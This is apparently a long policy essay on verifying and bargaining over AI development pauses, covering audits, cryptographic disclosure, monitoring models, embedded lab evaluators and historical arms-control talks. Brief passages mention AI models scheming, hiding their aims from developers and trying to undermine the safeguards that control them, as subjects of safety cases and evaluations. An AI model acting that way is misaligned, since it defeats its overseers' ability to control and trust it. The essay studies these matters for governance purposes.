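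A rival's warning is stronger evidence when a lab can check it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the lab thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious danger, and that its rival would send a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real. If the rival would send a false warning only 5% of the time when there is no danger, hearing a warning raises the lab's estimate to 67%. If the lab thinks that rate is 45%, its estimate rises to only 18%. Now suppose that, in the second case, the lab can repeat the rival's test, which exposes nine out of ten false warnings and never wrongly rejects a true one. A warning that passes this check raises the estimate to 69%.

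The ICML paper also examines whether existing early warning systems are strategy-proof, meaning that a lab can't gain by misreporting. It offers a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for scheming, in which an AI model hides its real aims from its developers. Strategy-proofness matters for proposals such as Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing, which depend on developers trusting one another's test results.

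Each developer sets its own thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High risk under its rules and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a test of multi-step cyberattacks in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview crossed no formal threshold, because Anthropic had none for cyberattacks. Anthropic says it held the model back for months anyway, so this is not an example of the trap. But a rival can't easily tell whether a lab's high or missing threshold reflects a technical judgement or a fear of falling behind.

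In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Labs could check some cost claims the same way, because a lab with similar chips could build a similar safeguard and measure its overhead. But the most worrying warnings will probably concern unreleased models, which a lab has much more reason to keep from its rivals.

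More transparency can also discourage racing firms from stopping early, at least at first, according to a paper quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*. If a firm will soon be able to see whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting to find out, so firms that trust each other only moderately may both wait. Stopping becomes self-enforcing again only once each firm can detect quickly enough whether the other has stopped.

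### Random audits

If a counterpart can punish false claims, it doesn't have to check all of them. In the running example, a low-cost developer gains 4 units by claiming a high cost. Suppose an auditor checks a share *a* of high-cost claims at random, and that a developer caught lying loses the 4 units and pays a penalty *F*. A lie then earns 4(1 − *a*) − *aF* on average, which is zero or less when

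*a* ≥ 4 / (4 + *F*).

Auditing one claim in four is enough to deter lying when the penalty is 12 units. Without a penalty, a developer risks nothing by lying, so the auditor has to check every claim.

Auditing can cost much less than paying developers to be honest. If nobody lies, the counterpart can offer each developer the deal it would offer if it knew that developer's cost. It then gains 10.25 units on average, compared with 8.5 from the best menu. Half of developers truthfully claim a high cost and the auditor checks a quarter of those claims, so one in eight negotiations involves an audit. The counterpart does better with audits than with the menu as long as each audit costs less than 14 units. Without a penalty for lying, it would need an audit in half of negotiations, and each audit would have to cost less than 3.5 units.

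The counterpart has to commit to the audits. Once audits have made developers honest, each further one looks like a waste of money, but developers will start lying again if they expect the counterpart to stop. An independent auditor with its own budget, choosing which claims to audit by public lottery, would avoid this problem.

#### Auditor error

Now suppose the auditor misses 20% of the false claims it checks and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones. A developer whose claim the auditor rejects loses the deal and pays the penalty.

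| Penalty | Share of claims a perfect auditor must check | Share this auditor must check | Honest high-cost developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Checking every claim is not enough | – |
| 4 | 50% | 63% | 0.25 |
| 12 | 25% | 31% | 0.38 |
| 36 | 10% | 13% | 0.45 |

An honest high-cost developer gains nothing from its deal in this example, so even these small expected losses would make it refuse. With a penalty of 12, the counterpart would have to pay the developer about 0.4 units more to get it to accept. The extra payment also makes lying more attractive, so the share of claims that need auditing rises from 31% to 34%.

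Larger penalties reduce the need for audits but make mistakes more damaging. With a penalty of 36 units, an honest developer has slightly more than a 1% chance of having to pay it, and a small company might not survive that loss.

Requiring a second auditor to agree greatly reduces the risk to honest developers. If a developer is penalized only when two auditors independently reject its claim, the chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim falls from 10% to 1%, and the chance of catching a false one falls from 80% to 64%. With a penalty of 12, the auditors would have to check 39% of claims, but an honest developer's expected loss would fall to about 0.05 units. The benefit is smaller if both auditors are likely to misread the same ambiguous log.

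When an auditor can't tell true claims from false ones, auditing does more harm than good. An auditor judging what a lost lead was worth might reject honest and dishonest claims equally often. With a penalty of 12, an honest developer would then lose 3 units on average if audits were frequent enough to deter lying. This loss equals the information rent the counterpart pays a low-cost developer under the best menu.

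The auditors under the White House accord will examine safety controls, not claims about cost. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties. If negotiators extended it to cost claims without adding any, a company caught lying would face only whatever reputational damage or legal trouble followed.

### Disclosure on agreed terms

A developer may have good reason to keep its records private even if they would prove its claim. Records of a test may reveal how the developer trains its models or when it plans to release the next one. A counterpart that learns the developer's exact cost may also refuse to pay more than that. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies parties who would rather leave the other side uncertain than let it know everything.

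In the running example, a counterpart that strongly suspects a low cost offers 5 units for 5 months, which a high-cost developer refuses. If the developer opened its records, the counterpart would offer 8 units for 4 months, which would only cover the developer's cost. If opening them also exposed secrets, at a loss of 3 units to the developer, it would end up 3 units worse off than with no deal. It therefore keeps its records closed, and the parties miss a deal that would have created 8 units of value.

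*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyses a similar case involving war. A country with a strong army could get a fair settlement by letting its rival inspect its forces, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point, which the rival would then attack. The country therefore refuses the inspection, and the two countries fight.

In their solution, the country discloses only if its rival has already committed to acceptable terms. In the AI example, the counterpart could commit to paying 10 units for 4 months if the records show a high cost, and to using the records for nothing else. The developer would open its records only if the counterpart had made that commitment. The developer would then gain 2 units and the counterpart 6, instead of both gaining nothing.

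DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version of this result. Each party submits a commitment device, such as a computer program, that determines what it will do and disclose based on the others' devices. If every device fits the agreed plan, the parties disclose their information and carry out the plan. If one party submits something else, the others withhold their information from it and punish it. This lets the parties achieve any feasible outcome that leaves each of them, whatever its private information, at least as well off on average as if the others punished it. These outcomes include efficient deals that Myerson and Satterthwaite showed to be impossible when parties can't prove what they report about their private information.

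Two programs that each wait for the other to disclose could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program disclose unconditionally with a small probability. Otherwise, each program simulates the other and discloses only if the other would also disclose and cooperate. However, a dishonest party can occasionally exploit the unconditional disclosure.

DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper bound on what cooperation could achieve, and acknowledge that current systems lack the necessary abilities. For now, an escrow agent could roughly substitute by holding the developer's records and releasing them only after the counterpart signs its promise. But promises not to use a secret are hard to enforce, since a rival lab that changes its training methods can claim it had the idea independently.

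The counterpart may also want to keep secret how much it values a pause, which it would reveal by promising to pay a certain amount for each proven cost. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes cryptographic methods that let an organiser commit to a set of rules without revealing them, though participants would still find out if the organiser broke them.

### Proving a fact without handing over the records

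A developer doesn't need conditional disclosure if it can prove its cost without revealing anything sensitive. In the war example, a country that could prove its strength while hiding its weak point would do so at once, and unravelling would work again.

The simplest method is to have an auditor read everything but report only a conclusion, such as "the tests cost between $30 million and $40 million". An auditor can also ask the staff what an unclear entry means. But both sides have to trust the auditor's competence and discretion, which would be difficult for Washington and Beijing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) suggests that a jointly trusted panel could carry out sensitive technical assessments and publish its conclusions, with their range of uncertainty, while protecting its methods.

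Secure computation lets several parties calculate a result without showing one another their figures. For example, three labs with testing costs of $20 million, $50 million and $35 million could calculate the average. Each lab splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it (20 might become 70, −90 and 40), keeps one and sends one to each of the other labs. It then adds the number it kept to the two it receives and announces the sum. The three sums total $105 million, so the average is $35 million, but no lab has seen another's figure. Two labs that worked together could calculate the third's figure. The method doesn't check that the original figures were true.

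A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that hidden records meet a stated condition without revealing anything else about them. If a cloud provider signed every entry in its logs, a developer could prove that it had rented at least $30 million worth of chips that then sat idle. The proof would expose altered entries and false arithmetic, but not an entry that was false when the provider signed it or an ordinary training job mislabelled as a safety test.

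A developer could also show that it didn't invent an estimate for the negotiation. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes cryptographic commitment schemes, in which a sender fixes a value without revealing it and can later reveal only that value. Before talks began, a developer could commit to an estimate of what a pause would cost, then reveal it if someone challenged its claim. The rules would have to limit each developer to one estimate, because otherwise it could commit to a high one and a low one and reveal whichever suited it.

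Even limited disclosures may reveal more than the developer intended. Daley warns that a series of seemingly harmless totals could show how often a lab runs experiments, and that future AI systems may infer more from the stored data. He thinks monitoring systems should separate the claim from other information and let the inspected party verify what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leakage in six limited tasks, but Daley stresses that this doesn't show that such a system would work against a hostile state.

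The methods also differ in which parts of a developer's cost they can reach.

| Claim | What evidence can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on tests and idle chips | The amount, to an auditor or through a cryptographic proof | Whether the developer would have done some of the work anyway |
| Slower answers and extra refusals | The difference on chosen workloads, if an auditor can switch the safeguard off | Whether those workloads are typical |
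| Lost revenue | What the company forecast before the delay | What customers would have bought |
| Lost lead | What managers told the board it was worth | What it was really worth |
| Reservation price | At most, the terms the board approved | Whether the board would accept worse terms |

Internal documents are the best evidence available for the last two claims. An auditor who read them could expose a developer that told the government a delay would be ruinous after telling its board it would be harmless. The documents are most useful if managers wrote them before they expected outsiders to read them. Once audits become routine, managers who want concessions can exaggerate the estimate in their board papers to match the one they give the government.

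## Monitoring conduct instead of believing cost claims

A developer can exaggerate what a pause costs it and still stop training when it promised to. If the other parties can see that it has stopped, and can respond in time if it starts again, they can keep the agreement going without learning what the pause really costs the developer. Conduct is easier to observe than cost, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

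Monitoring doesn't stop a party from overpaying, though. In the running example, a low-cost developer that claims a high cost gets 8 units for a 4-month pause that costs it 4. Inspectors could watch its clusters for all four months and find nothing wrong, because the developer would keep every term of the deal.

Cost claims still affect who joins, since a party that finds the terms too harsh won't sign, however good the inspectors are. Somebody also has to pay for the inspectors, and the amount each party will pay depends on how much it gains from the agreement, which it may also have reason to misstate.

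### How much monitoring a pause needs

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much monitoring a pause between two countries would need and how much monitoring they would be willing to pay for. Each country either pauses or secretly keeps advancing. The table shows what a country gets in Gan's example, before paying for monitoring.

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
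|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Survival is worth 1 unit to each country, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the countries split evenly if both pause or both develop. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one develops and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 units from a country's payoff, and developing subtracts 0.8. If both pause, each country has a 90% chance of receiving 3 units, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

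Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 1.0.

Now suppose that inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month. The response window, *w*, is the number of months the other country has to react before the programme becomes decisive. The chance that inspectors find nothing in that time is *e*^(−*mw*). If they do find the programme in time, the other country restarts its own, and both get 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

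1.0 + 2.2*e*^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5,

which means that *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. This is the deterrence condition. With a response window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032, so inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find a secret programme.

The participation condition sets an upper limit on monitoring. In the example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and pausing together instead of racing raises it by 1.5 units, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

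To meet the deterrence condition, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, because a country loses 1.5 units if it is caught cheating and gains only 0.7 if it isn't. But with that much monitoring, a country that ran a secret programme anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Keeping that chance down to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and cost a government 5.2 units, more than three times what it gains from the pause. Monitoring that would deter a rival that weighs these gains and losses could therefore be far too weak to reassure a government that doubts its rival will do so.

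The threat to restart also has to be believable. It is believable in the example, because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait.

### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's example, one country is six months ahead of another, but the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer of these ideas left to absorb as it gets closer.

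However, chips keep accumulating during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause therefore catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain left after paying for it |
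|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than accept the inspections this requires. This result assumes a planned pause of 36 months, an immediate restart once inspectors find a violation, and a fixed 12 months for the follower to react if the leader cheats. The next table shows how that date changes when one assumption is varied.

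| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower's time to react shrinks too | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

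In the second row, the agreement requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, with verification. Gan's simulations suggest this would cut the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third, so he lowers the chance of catastrophe under a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%. That makes the pause more valuable, so cheating is less attractive and monitoring is easier to justify. In the third row, the pause doesn't collapse after month 31.8. The leader would restart on schedule at month 36, before a cheating follower could catch up, so the game no longer applies.

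The last row matters most for rivals of similar strength. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research would catch up in only 4.4 months, even from six months behind. A pause between the two could at least begin if monitoring cost half as much. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a pause among them may also depend on low monitoring costs, although Gan's model is about countries.

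These dates are not forecasts. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the game uses milder risks than the scenario behind his simulations, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. In that scenario, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a version where full-speed development carries a 25% risk, the pause is worth so little that it can hold only until month 0.1.

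Gan also assumes that inspectors never make false accusations. He treats being overtaken as decisive, even though the leader in his simulation would still reach the most advanced systems first. Adequate monitoring also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two countries that expect each other to race will still race.

The window shrinks because computing power grows, so this result depends less on the invented payoffs. It appears in every variant Gan tried that had a window. Negotiators could respond by making inspections more frequent as a pause goes on. They could also limit the number of new chips, which would slow the shrinking directly.

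### What happens if a party misstates its gain

Gan assumes that both countries know what the pause is worth to each of them. Suppose instead that only the follower knows what pausing costs it, and that the leader believes whatever the follower says.

The follower's true cost is 0.2 units, but it claims 0.3. Its apparent gain from the pause falls from 1.5 to 1.4 units, so the most monitoring it seems willing to pay for falls from 0.056 to 0.052. The claim also makes the follower seem more eager to cheat, so the leader wants more monitoring. The critical window rises to 8.7 months, and the pause seems to become unworkable in month 11 or 12 instead of month 18.9. If the follower claims a cost of 0.5, the critical window is 13.6 months and no pause seems possible.

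When the agreement needs monitoring, a country that exaggerates how badly a pause hurts it therefore gives others a reason to watch it more closely. It may still exaggerate if that wins it larger concessions, or if others agree to pay its share of the monitoring.

A country that intends to cheat would rather understate its cost. Suppose the two countries review the agreement in month 12 and the follower claims a cost of 0.1. The leader would think monitoring worth 1.00 units per country was enough to deter cheating, when it takes 1.20. With only 1.00, cheating would be worth 2.6 units on average to the follower, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement.

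As with a bond, the leader can plan for the highest plausible cost instead of relying on the follower's word. If the leader is sure that the follower's cost is no more than 0.3, it can choose enough monitoring to deter a follower whose cost is 0.3. At the start of the pause, this costs each country 1.02 units instead of 0.86. The extra 0.16 units is the cost of not having to believe the follower. The pause would also have to end in month 11 or 12, unless the leader learned more about the follower's cost by then.

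### Monitoring that exposes secrets

In Gan's model, monitoring uses up resources but has no other drawback. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that its main drawback is often the risk to a country's security. Inspectors have to see enough to assure the other side that a country is complying, but what they see may also help the other side attack it. If no amount of inspection is both reassuring and safe, the countries will keep arming even though both would save money by agreeing to stop.

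Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in three cases: Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers' military competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq had some reason to fear inspectors. American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used the UN inspection team to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications.

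Three cases, though important, can't show how often the problem prevents an agreement. The problem is also hard to distinguish from bad faith. A country that plans to cheat will say that inspections threaten its security, just as a vulnerable country will, and this claim is usually no easier for others to check than a claim about cost.

In Gan's model, countries would be willing to give up less for monitoring if it reduced their security. If inspectors exposed secrets worth 0.4 units to each country, the pause could hold only until about month 9. If the loss exceeded 0.64 units, neither country would agree to a pause.

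Inspections of AI developers could expose secrets such as a model's design and training methods, which a rival could copy much more easily than a missile. If the follower learned the leader's ideas this way, it could catch up faster, and the inspections would shorten the response window they were supposed to protect. A later section describes how American and Soviet missile inspectors dealt with a similar problem.

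### What inspectors could observe

A verification agreement between the United States and China would have to begin with claims specific enough to check, such as "this data centre contains 50,000 chips, and none of them is training a new model" rather than "neither country is racing". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a report by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn policy goals into such claims and describes three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The researchers caution that these methods vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing, and talks with governments and companies.

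The simplest method is for each country to declare its computing power and let others look for what it left out. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, have drafted a treaty along these lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Governments would find chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

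The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues think their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though better algorithms could weaken it by letting developers build the same model with less computing power. They also acknowledge that the scheme might leak sensitive information.

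Counting chips doesn't show what the chips are doing. An inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special equipment. Researchers have therefore proposed chips that report on their own use, and separate devices that record the traffic between chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design with network taps that would not require either side to trust the other's chips. Lawfare suggests that the United States and China could use cryptographic methods like those described earlier for cost records to check each other's compliance. Some recent Nvidia chips can already protect less sensitive calculations this way on a small scale. Checking the most secret work would first require large investments in the security of data centres.

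| What others want to know | How they might find out | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips there are, and where | Declarations, sales records, electricity use, inspections | Possible with existing methods, but small hidden clusters are hard to rule out |
| Whether a data centre is training a model | Continuous physical access, network taps | Early designs that need building and testing |
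| Whether a training run followed the rules | Secure chips, cryptographic proofs | Limited use today for less sensitive work |
| Whether staff are evading the rules | Whistleblowers, outside evaluators inside the company | Evaluators have recently started work at two American companies |

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led survey from 2025, is more optimistic than this table may suggest. It concludes that, even under pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative new technology. It estimates that with serious effort they could verify rules for AI development in data centres within a few years. A pause that began next month would have to rely on older methods, especially inspections and intelligence. The UN policy brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that developers' own reports don't replace outside verification.

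### What access evaluators have received

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than inspectors who count chips. In September, Amodei promised to give them lasting access similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By mid-November both companies had announced arrangements, with quite different terms.

Anthropic has gone further. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says it has started giving such access to a team from METR. The team has six people, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. METR also evaluates OpenAI, so Anthropic has an obvious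 reason to keep the architecture secret, but an evaluator might need to understand it to assess some risks.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish. Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication during negotiations because they feared leaking trade secrets.

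OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed one. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether its models try to undermine the safeguards that control them. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can say publicly how such limits affect its conclusions, but it can publish information it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms that information or Apollo can establish it independently.

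METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Another evaluator, Transluce, has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Another firm, Goodfire, will help monitor and debug training runs, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main audience for this work is OpenAI's own researchers.

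In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since an employee doing similar work wouldn't normally need the company's approval for each conversation. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still expand access.

More access would help only if evaluators had time to use it. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as far less reliable than human researchers.

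None of these evaluators is assigned to certify a pause. The METR team at Anthropic might notice a large secret training run, but under the announced terms its job is to assess risk, not to account for every chip. Both companies also chose their evaluators and can end the arrangement if no law requires it. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, called such audits "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish the details. The US government might accept METR's word about an American company, but the Chinese government has little reason to, and the announced arrangements include no Chinese evaluators or developers.

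### Pauses and shared tests

A developer that breaks a pause has to do something it promised not to do, and a large training run leaves traces. Under a shared testing regime, it can break its promise by doing too little. It might test a weaker version of a model, keep its best model for internal use, or put little effort into finding dangerous abilities. (In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress of this kind can undermine joint pacing as well.)

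A half-hearted test can produce the same certificate as a thorough one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, a thorough test would find the ability 90% of the time and a half-hearted test 40% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability is about 2% after the thorough test and 13% after the half-hearted one. Someone who sees only the pass can't tell which figure applies. An evaluator inside the company could repeat some of the tests or check how much staff time and computing power went into them.

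Testing just before release can also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem. Some of the most serious risks arise when a company uses a model internally. If shared testing covered only released models, a developer could avoid it by delaying a release while its own researchers used the model. Evaluators would need to know which models exist, and a developer with a secret lead would be especially reluctant to tell them.

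Deadlines can also weaken monitoring. In a proposed American framework, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate each advanced model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that CAISI could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time. A developer could also avoid scrutiny by answering questions slowly until the deadline passed. Not counting the time CAISI spends waiting for information from the developer would remove the incentive to delay.

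A pause is easier to define than shared testing, and its violations are easier to see, but one undetected violation could be decisive. A skipped or careless test usually gives a developer a smaller advantage, and the parties can correct it by testing the model again, unless the model has already caused harm or its weights are public. The response window also matters less with testing, because developers can keep improving their models while they comply. A testing agreement may therefore work with weaker monitoring than a pause would need.

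Cost claims matter more under shared testing than under a pause, because a developer decides every day how much effort to put into its tests. Altman wrote in September that safety cases and monitoring "have significant costs". If that is true, a developer can save a lot by doing them badly. Evaluators should therefore check a developer's work more often on the tests it says are expensive, even if they doubt the figure.

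## Four arms-control negotiations under private information

Governments bargained over restraint long before AI developers did, and some of what they hid from each other is now in archives. Where those records exist, researchers can compare what a party said it could accept with what it would actually have accepted, and see what the other side believed at the time.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains why rivals keep such secrets even when doing so is dangerous. War harms both sides, so there is nearly always a settlement both would prefer to fighting. They could find it by telling each other how strong they are and what they would fight for. But each may get better terms by exaggerating, so the other has little reason to believe what it hears. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures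 against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders thought Russia would say so whether or not it was true. Their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

Governments also hide their strength. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan would have liked Russia to take its demands more seriously, but it could hardly prove how well prepared it was without spoiling the attack. A developer whose unreleased models are better than its rivals think has a similar problem.

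In each of the four arms-control negotiations below, at least one side misjudged or disputed something the other side knew about itself.

### The Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference on naval disarmament by proposing that the great naval powers scrap many of their battleships, including some still under construction, and stop building new ones. For every 10 tons of battleship that the United States and Britain each kept, Japan would keep 6. Japan's delegates replied that they needed 7.

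They had a military reason for this. Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack Japan would have to be about 50% larger than the defending fleet. At 10:7 the American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's, and at 10:6 it would be 67% larger. The final treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. At 10:7 Japan would have had 367,500 tons, so the dispute was over 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

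Hughes knew that the Japanese delegates could accept less than they said, because Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau in New York had broken Japan's diplomatic code before the conference. The bureau worked for the State Department and the Army, and over a few months its staff deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages, according to the US Army. On 28 November Tokyo sent its delegates a list of fallback positions. If they could not get 10:7, they were to try for 10:6.5. If that failed too, they could accept 10:6, provided that the other powers promised not to strengthen their bases in the Pacific. Tokyo also listed a fourth position, which it told them to avoid as far as possible.

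The Americans therefore held out for 10:6, and Japan accepted it in December. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to fortify most of their Pacific islands any further, and Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. In the running example's terms, Japan was a low-cost developer claiming a high cost, and the Americans could see its true cost before they made their offer.

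#### How much the codebreaking was worth

The US Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History* accepts that the decrypts helped the Americans force Japan down to 10:6, but adds that Japan might have ended up there anyway. Britain and the United States both demanded that ratio, and both had strong bargaining positions. The *New York Times* had also guessed Japan's limit without access to intercepted telegrams. Other accounts are less cautious. Popular ones treat the result as a triumph of codebreaking, and the NSA, whose predecessors include Yardley's bureau, writes that the United States out-negotiated Japan.

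Japan didn't do badly out of the deal either. It was the weakest of the three naval powers and would have fallen much further behind in an unrestricted building race. It also scrapped far fewer ships than the United States or Britain. If Japan strongly preferred 10:6 to a race, a patient negotiator could have insisted on that ratio without any decrypts, though with less confidence.

The most useful part of the telegram was the condition attached to 10:6. A negotiator who knew only the lowest ratio Japan would accept might have pressed for it without offering anything on fortifications, and Japan might have refused. The Americans could easily make that concession because Senators Henry Cabot Lodge and Oscar Underwood had told Elihu Root, another American delegate, that Congress would not pay for the Pacific bases the US Navy wanted. The United States therefore gave up bases it was unlikely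 to build in exchange for a ratio Japan would have liked to avoid. If Japan had been able to read American messages, it would have had a better idea of what that promise was worth.

It had few telegrams to read, because the conference took place in Washington and the Americans didn't need to telegraph their positions to anyone. British codebreakers, who were better than Yardley's, had the same difficulty and also couldn't intercept the main instructions from Tokyo.

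Two later conferences suggest that knowing the other side's limits doesn't guarantee good terms. In 1927 the naval powers met in Geneva to extend the ratios to smaller warships, and this time the British were reading the important American and Japanese messages. That knowledge couldn't keep the conference from collapsing, because Britain and the United States wanted incompatible things. At the London conference of 1930, Britain seems to have read the messages of every other delegation. But Ramsay MacDonald, the prime minister, had granted many of the American demands before the conference began, so he had little left to bargain with.

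An intercepted instruction is also good evidence only while its author thinks it is private, because a government that knows its messages are being read can write them to influence whoever is reading. After Yardley's 1931 memoir described how his bureau had read Japan's telegrams, Japanese officials could no longer assume that their messages were safe.

### The test-ban talks, 1962–63

By 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests for four years. The hardest problem was underground testing. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect many small tremors there but could not distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some of these tremors each year, but Soviet leaders regarded the inspectors as spies.

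In December 1962, a few weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would allow two or three inspections a year. He said he understood from Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, that two to four would be enough, so the way to an agreement was now clear. Dean had talked with Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, in New York that autumn.

Kennedy answered that Dean had mentioned only a number between eight and ten. The United States had previously asked for between twelve and twenty inspections, so this was a large concession, and Kennedy had hoped Khrushchev would make a similar one. Khrushchev had gone from offering no inspections to offering two or three, so each leader thought he had made a concession and the other now had to respond.

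#### What Dean said

Kuznetsov repeated the claim in Geneva in February 1963, this time saying that Dean had offered three inspections and three automatic seismic stations. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) denied ever suggesting either figure.

By Dean's account, Kuznetsov raised the number himself in late October, asking whether the United States could accept two or three inspections, each by Soviet invitation. Dean replied "emphatically no", but added that the Soviet Union would find the Americans reasonable if it accepted obligatory inspections in principle. When they met again in November, the day after the American elections, Kuznetsov read out a memorandum in which Khrushchev demanded a maximum of two or three inspections. Kuznetsov also reminded Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number.

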